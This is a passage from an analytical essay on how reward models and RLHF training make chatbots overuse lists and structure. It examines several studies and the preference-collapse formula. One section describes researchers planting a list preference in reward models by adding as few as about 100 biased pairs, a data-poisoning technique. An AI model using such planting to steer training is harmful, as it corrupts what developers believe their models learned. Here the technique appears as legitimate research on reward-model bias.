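Their sample pair for structure answers a question about the health benefits of exercise. One version names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, and the other numbers the same three benefits. Because both versions divide the subject into the same three parts, a preference for the numbered one doesn't show whether a reward model favours answers that split a subject into more parts.

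The study uses two measures. For each pair *i*, let *m<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the reward model gives a higher score to the version with more of the feature, and let *h<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if most raters prefer that version. Otherwise each is 0. Over *N* pairs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the reward model scores the response with the feature higher. Miscalibration here means how often the model and the majority of raters disagree, not how well anyone's confidence is calibrated.

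The team tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. On average, the models scored the structured version higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs, and people preferred it just as often. Structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features, reported as about 15 per cent in one part of the paper and 12.6 per cent in another. The models favoured length and jargon much more often than people did. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent.

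Low miscalibration doesn't show that the reward models could tell when a list was suitable. Two judges who each independently picked the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time would disagree on about 19 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.895 × 0.105). The reward models disagreed with people only slightly less often than that. People preferred the plainer version in roughly ten pairs out of a hundred, and the reported miscalibration implies that the reward models agreed with them on only three or four of those. These numbers are too small to rely on, but these cases matter most because a good reward model has to recognise when people would rather have prose.

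The 89.5 per cent also overstates how strongly people prefer structure, because it counts the pairs where a majority chose the structured version, and raters often disagreed. Judging from the reported rate of agreement, raters were unanimous on only about 42 per cent of the structure pairs, and individual raters chose the structured version roughly three quarters of the time. That share is close to the 74 per cent for bulleted answers in the Community Alignment data.

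Skew overstates the strength of a preference in a similar way. A reward model that had learned exactly this three-to-one preference would score the structured version about 1.1 points higher. On pairs that differed only in layout, it would pick the structured version every time, so its skew would be 100 per cent even though it had accurately learned a moderate preference.

The paper's appendix prints the prompt for removing flattery where the prompt for turning lists back into prose should be. This is probably a copying mistake. If the team had used the flattery prompt for that step, many pairs would have contained two structured answers, and people would hardly have favoured one version so consistently.

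### Broad headings with little under them

Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs for vagueness, a result that may be more relevant to overstated separability than the result for structure. To make an answer vaguer, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to touch briefly on a wider range of aspects without much detail on any of them. The reverse prompt told it to pick the most relevant aspect and cover it in depth, at about the same length. These rewrites change how an answer divides up its topic as well as how it is worded.

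In their example, someone asks how natural language processing researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. The vague answer makes a general remark under each of several headings, such as "Data Utilization", "Technological Approaches" and "Diverse Applications". The specific answer explains what newer language models changed and how researchers adapt them to ambiguous dialogues. Most human judges preferred the specific answer, but the vague one got the higher reward score. Across all 100 pairs, the reward models scored the vague version higher about 61 per cent of the time.

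The tenant's five causes of high rent, with two sentences on each, look a lot like the vague answer. However, three of the researchers were the human judges for this feature because the questions required expert knowledge, whereas crowdworkers judged the other four. Experts may notice empty headings that crowdworkers would miss, so the gap may partly be between experts and ordinary raters. A vague answer also doesn't necessarily claim that its parts are independent. The result shows that reward models can favour breadth over depth where knowledgeable readers don't, which is similar to, but not the same as, favouring a misleading division.

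The team also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. Developers increasingly use chatbots this way to compare models and label training data. The chatbots' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

### Who labelled the training data

To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers was a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4 per cent of the time.

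The paper attributes these choices to human annotators, but people made few of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the source of every label:

| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People, on whether to refuse a request | 6,709 | 8% |
| People, on the quality of answers | 7,221 | 9% |

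In the safety pairs, the chosen answer refuses a harmful request or complies with a harmless one, so layout plays no part in the choice. People judged quality in only the remaining 9 per cent or so of the collection. The 65.5 per cent therefore mostly reflects which answers another reward model scored highly.

It may not show a preference for lists either. Half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are maths problems, and another 14 per cent concern coding. For each prompt, the chosen answer was the highest-scoring of five and the rejected answer was the lowest. Good solutions to maths problems often use numbered steps, so answers with lists could score higher there because their reasoning is correct. The count also doesn't control for length, which had a large effect in the LMArena regressions.

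### Removing lists and adding them

ArmoRM's own response to lists is known from an earlier study. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers from seven chatbots, selected those that contained a list, and made a second version of each without it. They did the same for bold type, with 200 pairs for each feature. An evaluator that ignored the feature would have a win rate of 50 per cent. With ties counted as half a win, the results were:

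| Evaluator | Win rate with list (%) | Win rate with bold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 93.5 | 97 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.75 | 99.25 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 84 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.75 | 89.5 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 68.5 | 95.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 50.5 | 98 |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 50 | 37.5 |

These evaluators all date from 2024 or earlier, and their preferences vary widely. ArmoRM was neutral on lists but almost always preferred bold type. Chatbots' lists often have bold labels, so ArmoRM's preference for bold may have favoured lists in the Skywork data. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX with further training against several other biases, and the win rate for lists rose from 68.5 per cent with FsfairX to 84 per cent with OffsetBias. Evidently, developers can accidentally strengthen the preference for lists while trying to reduce other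 biases.

Zhang and colleagues only removed lists and did not rewrite twice. Removing a list's markers can leave a string of fragments that reads worse than ordinary prose, so some of these win rates may reflect clumsy text. But the same flaw would affect every evaluator, and two of them were neutral.

The study also tested how easily a reward model acquires the preference. The researchers started with UltraFeedback, a collection labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair that contained a list. A reward model trained on the rest was almost neutral, with a win rate of 51 per cent for lists. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list always beat an otherwise identical answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the win rate rose to 77.5 per cent. Even 0.14 per cent, or at most about 100 pairs, raised it to 71.5 per cent. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward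 Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a win rate of 92.5 per cent for a mixture with 1.4 per cent of such list pairs and half as many for bold, but it follows the same method closely and may not be an independent test.

The test shows that a reward model can learn to prefer lists from very few examples when nothing contradicts them. It is therefore plausible that a small, consistent group of labels could determine how a reward model treats layout. The test doesn't show that reward models exaggerate weak preferences, because the added pairs were unanimous and the rest of the data contained no lists that could have counted against them. In real data, lists sometimes lose, and a reward model can learn from those cases too.

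### Layout against correctness

A preference for lists does little harm if it only settles ties between equally good answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) is a widely used test of whether style can outweigh correctness. It covers general chat, maths, code and safety. Each prompt comes with a good answer and a bad one, and GPT-4o rewrote both in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing each version of the good answer with each version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The good answer has the richer style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the bad answer has the richer style in the three hard ones.

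In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, higher than the correct sentence.

Later papers ran the same benchmark on newer models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested a series of models trained on 26 million curated pairs. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a new reward model on the original Skywork data. The table gives a selection of their accuracies in per cent, where guessing would score 50:

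| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (2025) | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest model (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best model (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on the Skywork data (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

Most of these models did worse than guessing when style favoured the bad answer. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model avoided this. Its developers had people check labels with search engines and other tools, used those labels to guide large-scale automatic labelling, and added pairs whose labels they had reversed. The smaller models in the series, trained on the 26 million curated pairs alone, improved much less, with hard scores between about 55 and 70 per cent.

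RM-Bench is less informative about lists than about style in general, because two of its three hard comparisons set a short good answer against a detailed bad one. In the chat questions, the short good answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the bad Markdown answers average 489, so length could account for much of the failure. *SteerRM* provides better evidence on layout. It identifies internal features of the reward models that respond to bold markers, list markers and headings, mostly in the first three layers after the input layer. Suppressing ten of these features raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 7.3 points on average. At least part of the bias is therefore a response to visible formatting rather than to how an answer divides up the problem.

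The benchmark also has no human score for comparison. People might choose the attractive wrong answer too, especially in maths and code, where checking takes effort. The low scores on the hard comparisons show that many reward models judge correctness poorly, but not that they favour lists more than people do.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models with people's votes on LMArena, using only votes in which the winning answer was shorter than the losing one and had no more formatting. Five reward models agreed with these votes between 20 and 51 per cent of the time. One of the newer ones, a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model, agreed with only 23 per cent of them, although it scored 60 per cent on the hard part of RM-Bench.

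This result is hard to interpret because of how the votes were selected. Suppose voters prefer the longer, more formatted answer 60 per cent of the time, and nothing else distinguishes the answers. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would always pick the more formatted answer, so it would disagree with every vote in a set containing only the other 40 per cent.

### Whether reward models invent, copy or exaggerate the preference

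Reward models probably learn the preference for lists from their training data. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained without any lists was neutral on them, as were two of the seven public evaluators. Bold type is a slight exception, since a model trained without any bold text still favoured it, with a win rate of 57.5 per cent.

The four Skywork models, at least, are better described as copying people's preference for structure, since they favoured structured answers about as often as most people did. But people judged quality in only 9 per cent of the Skywork pairs, so the models can't have learned the preference mainly from them. GPT-4 and ArmoRM may have passed on preferences from their own training, or the better answers in the data may have contained lists more often. The models' agreement with people could be partly a coincidence, and a reward model trained on other labels might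 agree with people less.

The evidence that reward models exaggerate human preferences is strongest for features other than lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues found large gaps between models' and people's preferences on length and jargon. The gap on length plausibly comes from the training data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the longer answer is chosen in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs across open datasets. Although this imbalance is mild, reward models trained on such data produce scores that correlate strongly with length. Answers with more items tend to be longer, so a model that favours length can also favour extra division, even if it favours list markers no more than people do.

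The available evidence suggests that reward models favor lists by about the right amount on average, but adjust too little to the question. People wanted plain text in only a few cases, and in most of those the reward models still scored the structured version higher. If that pattern holds in larger samples, average win rates will hide it, because people want lists for most ordinary questions.

These studies used ordinary questions and did not select them for being hard to divide. To study structure, Bharadwaj and colleagues used single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, which probably excluded many users who described a complicated situation. Their sample question, about the benefits of exercise, suits a list quite well. Tests of whether layout outweighs correctness tend to use problems with known answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), for example, adds step headers and labels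 to wrong solutions to maths problems and leaves the right ones in plain text.

A more direct test could use the field from the earlier example. One answer would list the separate gains from fertiliser and water, and the other would use the same layout but include their joint gain. Comparing their scores would show whether a reward model scores an answer higher for including the interaction, and repeating the comparison in prose would show whether the layout changes that.

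## How training turns a taste for lists into a habit

Even if a reward model scores lists only slightly higher than other formats, training can make a language model use them much more often. The size of the increase depends on how hard developers push the language model towards high scores and how often it wrote lists to begin with.

### From a small bonus to nearly every answer

RLHF usually balances two aims. The language model should earn high scores, but it should also stay close to the model it started as, because a model that pursues the score alone tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates. For a prompt *x*, training therefore looks for the probabilities π over answers *y* that maximise

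$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *r* is the score and π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π<sub>0</sub>) over the new model's answers, and it grows as the new model departs from the starting model. The weight β sets how strongly that departure is penalized.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This requires *r* − β log(π/π<sub>0</sub>) to be the same for every answer, which gives

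$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If lists earn a bonus of *b* points over prose, training multiplies the odds of a list by *e*<sup>*b*/β</sup>. The 65.5 per cent win rate of lists in the Skywork data corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points. The table shows how often a fully trained model would write lists with this bonus:

| Share of lists before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
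|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.5% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 27% | 41% | 57% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 9% | 16% | 97% |

At β = 0.1, even a model that rarely wrote lists ends up writing them almost every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the trained model reproduces the raters' split only when β is 1 and the starting model is evenly divided. With no penalty (β = 0), the best-scoring model gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51 to 49. They call it preference collapse when the model virtually ignores minority tastes.

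The calculation assumes that lists and prose earn the same range of scores apart from the bonus, that the bonus is the same for every question, and that training runs all the way to the optimum. In practice developers stop well before the optimum, which usually but not always leaves a milder habit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes toy models that were too simple to represent the ideal solution. At β = 0.02 they produced valid outputs 99.6 per cent of the time, but they concentrated on very few of them and ended up much further from the ideal than other models of the same simple kind.

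People who prefer prose lose most from this amplification. They cast 34.5 per cent of the votes in the example, yet at β = 0.1 they would get prose in about two answers out of a thousand. Still, a uniform policy isn't necessarily bad. Suppose 65.5 per cent of users always want lists, the rest always want prose, and the chatbot can't tell them apart. Giving everyone a list satisfies 65.5 per cent. Giving a random 65.5 per cent lists and the rest prose satisfies only 54.8 per cent (0.655² + 0.345²), because many users then get the other group's format.

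Training has a different effect if the preference depends on the question. Suppose raters choose lists 75 per cent of the time on four fifths of questions, such as requests for packing lists and recipes, but only 27.5 per cent of the time on the remaining fifth, such as questions about the causes of high rent. The average is again 65.5 per cent. At β = 0.1, training with a reward model that learned only the average would produce lists for 99.8 per cent of both kinds of question. Training with one that learned the difference would produce lists for almost all of the first kind and almost none of the second. Strong training therefore amplifies good judgement about format as readily as a crude preference. Reward models seem to adjust too little to the question, and training would make that fault much more visible.

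### What happened when researchers trained on the bias

Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave reward models a preference for lists, then used those models to train language models with three algorithms.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In the offline version, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the pair. Iterative DPO did this in three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, using new answers from the latest model in each round. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the language model keeps writing answers while the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model in small steps towards high-scoring answers.

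All three runs started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. They used a reward model with planted preferences for both lists and bold type. The researchers then counted how many answers to the questions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 varied prompts, contained each feature:

| Model | Answers with lists (%) | Answers with bold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0 | 0.4 |
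| Offline DPO | 44.8 | 4.2 |
| PPO | 46.9 | 22.7 |
| Iterative DPO | 55.6 | 26.9 |
| Earlier public model, iterative DPO | 48.7 | 41.5 |
| Earlier public model, PPO | 57.4 | 7.9 |

Lists became more common in every case, even without planted list pairs. The last two rows come from earlier models that started from the same checkpoint and trained on larger collections of preferences with no such pairs, and their use of lists rose by about as much. The planted preference was also realistic, since the biased reward model favoured lists in 80 per cent of matched pairs, which is within the range of public reward models.

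But the increases are far smaller than the formula predicts. Zhang and colleagues set β at 0.1 for DPO. At that setting, a bonus of 0.64 would multiply the odds of a list by about 600 and take a model from 27 per cent lists to 99.6 per cent. In their three runs, the odds rose by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.4. PPO's penalty was ten times weaker, which should have allowed a larger increase, yet PPO ended with a lower share of lists than iterative DPO. The runs were short, with one pass over the data for PPO and two for DPO. Many AlpacaEval questions, such as a request to sort a headline into a category, also can't sensibly be answered with a list. And when a reward model picks the best of five answers, differences in quality may often outweigh a small bonus for format. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction and limit of the effect than to its actual size.

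Training on freshly generated answers seems to matter more for format bias than the amount of data. Iterative DPO had about as much format bias after one round on 20,000 pairs as offline DPO had after 60,000. Each new round starts from a model that already writes more lists, so more of the answers the reward model scores contain lists. The researchers also reset the reference model π<sub>0</sub> after each round, so the penalty for moving away from it limited the change within a round but not the total. Three fully optimised rounds at a penalty strength of β = 0.1 would equal a single round at β = 0.033.

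A developer might not notice any of this, because the benchmark scores also improved. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10 to 33 per cent with iterative DPO. Some of that gain may be real, but the judge is GPT-4, which also favours lists.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied offline DPO to Meta's finished Llama 3 8B assistant, which already used many lists. They tried four reward models, and even training with the nearly neutral one, which had seen no lists in its own training, made lists and bold type more common.

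One possible explanation is that the reward model gave higher scores to something that tends to accompany lists, such as greater length or more items covered. A reward for covering more items would raise more concern about overstated separability than a reward for bullets, because it would affect how answers divide a subject and not only how they are laid out. The experiment can't confirm this, since it counted answers that contained lists and did not examine how they divided their subjects.

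Selection has a similar effect even without training. When the researchers had the same assistant write several answers and kept only the highest-scoring one, lists became more common as the number of candidates grew, whichever of the four reward models did the scoring. With the one biased towards both features, the share of answers with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent.

### A parallel in word choice

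Chatbots also overuse certain words, and for this habit researchers have re-created the rating step with human participants. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, one from before its training as an assistant and one from after, continue the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's.

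To test whether raters could have caused such shifts, they built 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length from the same keywords. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that the assistant favoured, and the other contained few. They recruited 400 participants, most of them in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded nearly half of the participants for inattention or implausibly fast answers, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of those words 52.4 per cent of the time.

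A preference that small would be almost impossible to notice in any one rater's choices. By the formula above, it equals about 0.1 points, enough to shift an even split to 72 per cent when β = 0.1. This supports Juzek and Ward's view that slight preferences can become entrenched when training applies them at scale.

The evidence for the preference itself is weaker than it first appears. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 of them. Another model allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but its reported significance comes from testing the estimate against zero, not against the 50 per cent that would mean no preference. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split remains plausible.

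The word "nuanced" does not fit the explanation well. In pairs where the favoured abstract contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Readers may have turned against the word because they associated it with chatbots, as Juzek and Ward suggest, or something else may have caused its spread. The preference for lists is much larger than 2.4 points and appears in several datasets, so the evidence that raters' choices contribute to the habit is stronger for lists than for words.

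### Lists in the text that models learn from

Preference training can only reward lists if the model already writes some. In *The Last Fingerprint*, the independent researcher E. M. Freeburg traces the habit to pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, much of it from the web. GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit all use Markdown, and developers select heavily for well-organised text. Freeburg argues that models learn from this material to structure their text, and that later training strengthens or weakens the tendency.

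The assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B used less Markdown than the raw version, which fits this argument because the raw model already had the tendency. But the samples were small. The assistant used 0.5 Markdown features per thousand words in that comparison, where it ran in compressed form on a local machine, and 1.9 in another test in the same paper, where it ran through a commercial service. A difference that large between two runs of one model suggests that neither figure is precise. Freeburg also admits that his account is hard to refute, because it can explain a high rate as amplification and a low rate as suppression.

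*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) offers a reason why pretraining could lead a model to use lists more often than its pretraining text does. Web text includes stories, arguments and forum chatter, but people mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and explanatory documents contain many more lists. Once a model has written "1.", it will also very probably go on to write "2." Across 13 models, numbered lists were about 19 times as common as in a large sample of human text, and bullets about 31 times. However, the sample mixes all kinds of documents, so these ratios overstate how much more often models use lists than a person answering the same question would.

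Mahapatra concludes that preference training does not make matters worse, because four pairs of raw and tuned models showed no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence. His measure averages 24 features, including semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", and a few enormous values for headings dominate it. The average more than doubled after tuning in three of the four pairs. It fell by 14 per cent in the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, and Freeburg's comparison also showed a decrease. With four pairs and such erratic values, the test could miss even a large effect on lists.

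Research on why chatbots give such similar answers to the same prompt also points to pretraining. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify this similarity but not introduce it, and that prompting alone could induce it in raw models. By contrast, *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in chatbots' stories to preference data, not pretraining text. The origin may therefore vary from habit to habit.

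### Lists in the example answers

Between pretraining and preference training comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It can pass on a style very efficiently. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell which model had written a text. After they fine-tuned two raw models on the same ChatGPT conversations, the classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They then fine-tuned copies of a third model on answers from either Llama or Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

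Layout is part of this style. A classifier could identify which of four assistants had written an answer 77.7 per cent of the time from the Markdown alone, with every word replaced by a placeholder. For the raw models the figure was 38.5 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Sun and colleagues think the figure is lower because raw models tend to write plain text, but that is hard to reconcile with Freeburg's count. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because their raw models continued web text while the assistants answered questions.

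These earlier stages can account for much of a model's use of lists. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the starting model used lists in 27 per cent of its answers before any preference training, about half the share it reached afterwards. It used almost no bold type, so nearly all of the later bolding came from preference training.

The contribution of each stage can vary a great deal between models, judging by a study of a related quantity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the meaning of 16 answers to the same prompt varied at each stage of training of Olmo 3, an open model, on 15 tasks. The Think version learned from reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a wider range of sources. Each change is a share of the raw model's diversity, in percentage points:

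| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct, which had more remaining before that stage. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model. Reinforcement learning applied to the raw model, without the other two stages, preserved 93 per cent of the diversity, but it mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, not answers that matched anyone's preferences.

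Diversity differs from formatting, since a model could write 16 lists with quite different contents. Still, the study is a reason not to assign a fixed share of any habit to preference training, which has little left to add if the example answers are already mostly lists.

### Developers' own choices

Developers can also increase or reduce formatting deliberately. In Freeburg's test of twelve assistants, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 6.3 Markdown features per thousand words of essay, while its later GPT-5.4 used none. Claude Sonnet 4 used 6.2, and the later Claude Opus 4.6 used about 1. Freeburg ran the test without system prompts, so the differences must come mainly from the models' training. The results don't show whether developers changed the examples, the preference data or the instructions to raters.

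When Freeburg asked for flowing prose without Markdown, eleven of the twelve models stopped using Markdown completely, and the twelfth nearly did. So visible formatting is quite easy to turn off, whether the instruction comes from a user or from a system prompt like Anthropic's. The count does not measure whether the essays then connected their points any better.

Open models may also be a poor guide to commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a "not X, but Y" construction that chatbots overuse in Mandarin. Commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Of twelve open checkpoints, including raw, fine-tuned and DPO versions, ten used it less than 0.5 times. Something in commercial training, which outsiders cannot inspect, produces a habit that these open versions mostly lack. The same could be true of lists, and if so,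 experiments like Zhang and colleagues' would underestimate the effect of commercial training.

None of these studies counts lists by both training stage and type of question, such as requests for recipes or questions about rents. Olmo 3's developers have released the model at every stage, so anyone could ask each version both types of question and count the lists in its answers.

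## Whether the structure misstates the problem

Counting lists at each stage of training would show when the habit forms, but not whether it makes answers less accurate. To test that, researchers would have to compare what a model claims about the links between causes before and after preference training. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from research on causal diagrams, the grammar of chatbots' prose, and the effects of requiring a particular format.

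### What a list of causes can leave out

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why homelessness is rising in their city. The answer lists five causes: a shortage of cheap homes, job losses, mental illness, addiction, and people leaving prison with nowhere to go. A bare list doesn't show how any two of these causes are related.

One cause can bring about another, as when someone loses a job and starts to drink heavily. Causes can also interact. For example, heavy drinking is more likely to make people lose their homes in a city where every landlord has twenty applicants. Interactions can involve more than two causes, so five causes allow 26 interactions (ten among pairs, ten among threes, five among fours and one among all five), though most are probably negligible.

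A list of causes may also misstate a problem substantially. Suppose a town has 100 households and 95 homes. Five households go without, and most of them include someone with an illness or addiction, because landlords prefer other applicants. A survey of homeless people would find a lot of illness and addiction, so both would belong on a list of causes. But if a clinic cured everybody, five households would still have no home. The shortage determines how many people are homeless, while illness and addiction mostly determine which people.

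Now suppose the town builds ten more homes. Three households remain homeless because someone in each is too ill to keep up a tenancy, and the clinic could help all three. Treatment would prevent three cases after the homes are built, but none before. Readers can't tell from five equal headings that the effect of treatment depends on the supply of homes, or which cause matters most.

Causes can also overlap. If 40 per cent of homeless people have a mental illness and 30 per cent have an addiction, the share with at least one could be from 40 to 70 per cent. Adding the two figures gives the right answer only if nobody has both. The list may also omit a cause, such as a cut in housing benefit. And homelessness can itself be a cause, since people without an address find it harder to get work, which makes it harder to rent. Such loops are especially easy to leave out because a list of causes doesn't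 include the outcome.

A numbered item can include any of this, so the question is how often models omit it and whether preference training makes them omit it more often.

### Causal diagrams drawn by models

Specialists in system dynamics, which studies how feedback makes a system change over time, draw causal loop diagrams. Arrows join the variables, with a plus sign if the two move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A closed chain of arrows is a feedback loop. The loop reinforces a change if it has an even number of minus signs and counteracts the change if it has an odd number. Experts have drawn many such diagrams, so researchers can check whether a language model finds the same links and loops.

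Models can do very well when a text states the links. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on turning written descriptions into causal maps. OpenAI's o1 got every relationship right. GPT-4o found all the links but sometimes got the sign wrong when the variables were falling. Results varied a lot between models, but the best scores rule out a general inability to represent connected causes. The homelessness question is harder because the model has to supply the links itself.

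Stories that leave the structure implicit caused more trouble. In *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*, Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three textbook stories that each illustrate a common feedback pattern and come with a correct diagram. GPT-4o recognised two of the patterns every time. It often mistook the third, in which growth slows as it meets a limit, for a different pattern with a similar rise and fall. It identified the third pattern correctly after the researchers added definitions of the patterns to the prompt.

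GPT-4o usually found the textbook's variables but added others, and it did worse on the links between variables. The extra variables came with extra links, so the diagrams didn't make the parts look more independent than they were. The additions look like a tendency to divide a problem too finely, but three stories are too few to establish one.

Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*, studied population change, a problem closer to homelessness. They asked ChatGPT-4o for a diagram of it and compared the result with one that experts had drawn in workshops. Some of what the model labelled as loops did not close. But the model also contributed feedback involving education, urbanisation and modernisation that complemented the experts' diagram. The researchers cite an earlier program built on a language model that found only about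 60 per cent of the causal links in expert-developed models. It is hard to say how poor that result is without knowing how often two experts agree.

Some omissions are easy to correct. In *LLM-Powered, Expert-Refined Causal Loop Diagramming via Pipeline Algebra* (2025), a senior practitioner found that a model's diagram lacked standard patterns. After a one-hour rewrite of the instructions, the model produced a diagram that followed accepted conventions and captured the system better. The model could evidently draw the connections but had not done so under the original instructions.

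Models also divide the same subject into different numbers of parts. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) reports causal maps that two models extracted from the same newspaper article about ChatGPT. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 12 concepts with a simple prompt and 15 with a guided one, while GPT-4.1 identified 24 and 20. A reader who sees only the 12-concept map could easily assume that the subject has 12 parts.

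Describing a causal map in prose can also lose links. In *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025), a model described a causal map in ordinary text and then reconstructed the map from that text alone. The reconstruction kept the strong links but lost weak ones. Dropping weak links would be a sensible simplification in a near-decomposable system, but it becomes a problem when many weak links add up to a strong effect or a weak link closes an important loop.

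All these researchers asked for causal links, whereas most chatbot users ask an open question and take whatever structure they get. Software for analysing interviews is partly comparable. In *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted 300 items of qualitative research by the kind of structure they produced. The levels, from lowest to highest, were static themes, stages in time, causal pathways and feedback. Tools based on language models mostly produced structures near the lowest level, even when the task called for a fuller explanation.

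Such a tool might sort interviews with homeless people into "debt", "illness" and "family breakdown" and stop there. This is partly because the developers asked it to extract themes, a standard task that software can do cheaply. The survey is little evidence of what the same models would write if asked how debt and illness affect each other.

### Connections in ordinary prose

Linguists can measure how a text connects its points by labelling the relation between each passage and its neighbours, such as elaboration, contrast or cause. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) reports that model-written texts contained unusually many elaborations and causes, while human texts contained more attributions to sources and relations of time.

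The surplus of elaborations fits the idea that models state a point, add detail and move on. The surplus of causes may not contradict this idea, because a cause label doesn't show what the cause is connected to. Each item in the homelessness list could contain a causal sentence, such as "high rents push people out of their homes". The answer would then have five causal relations without explaining how the items in any of the ten pairs are related.

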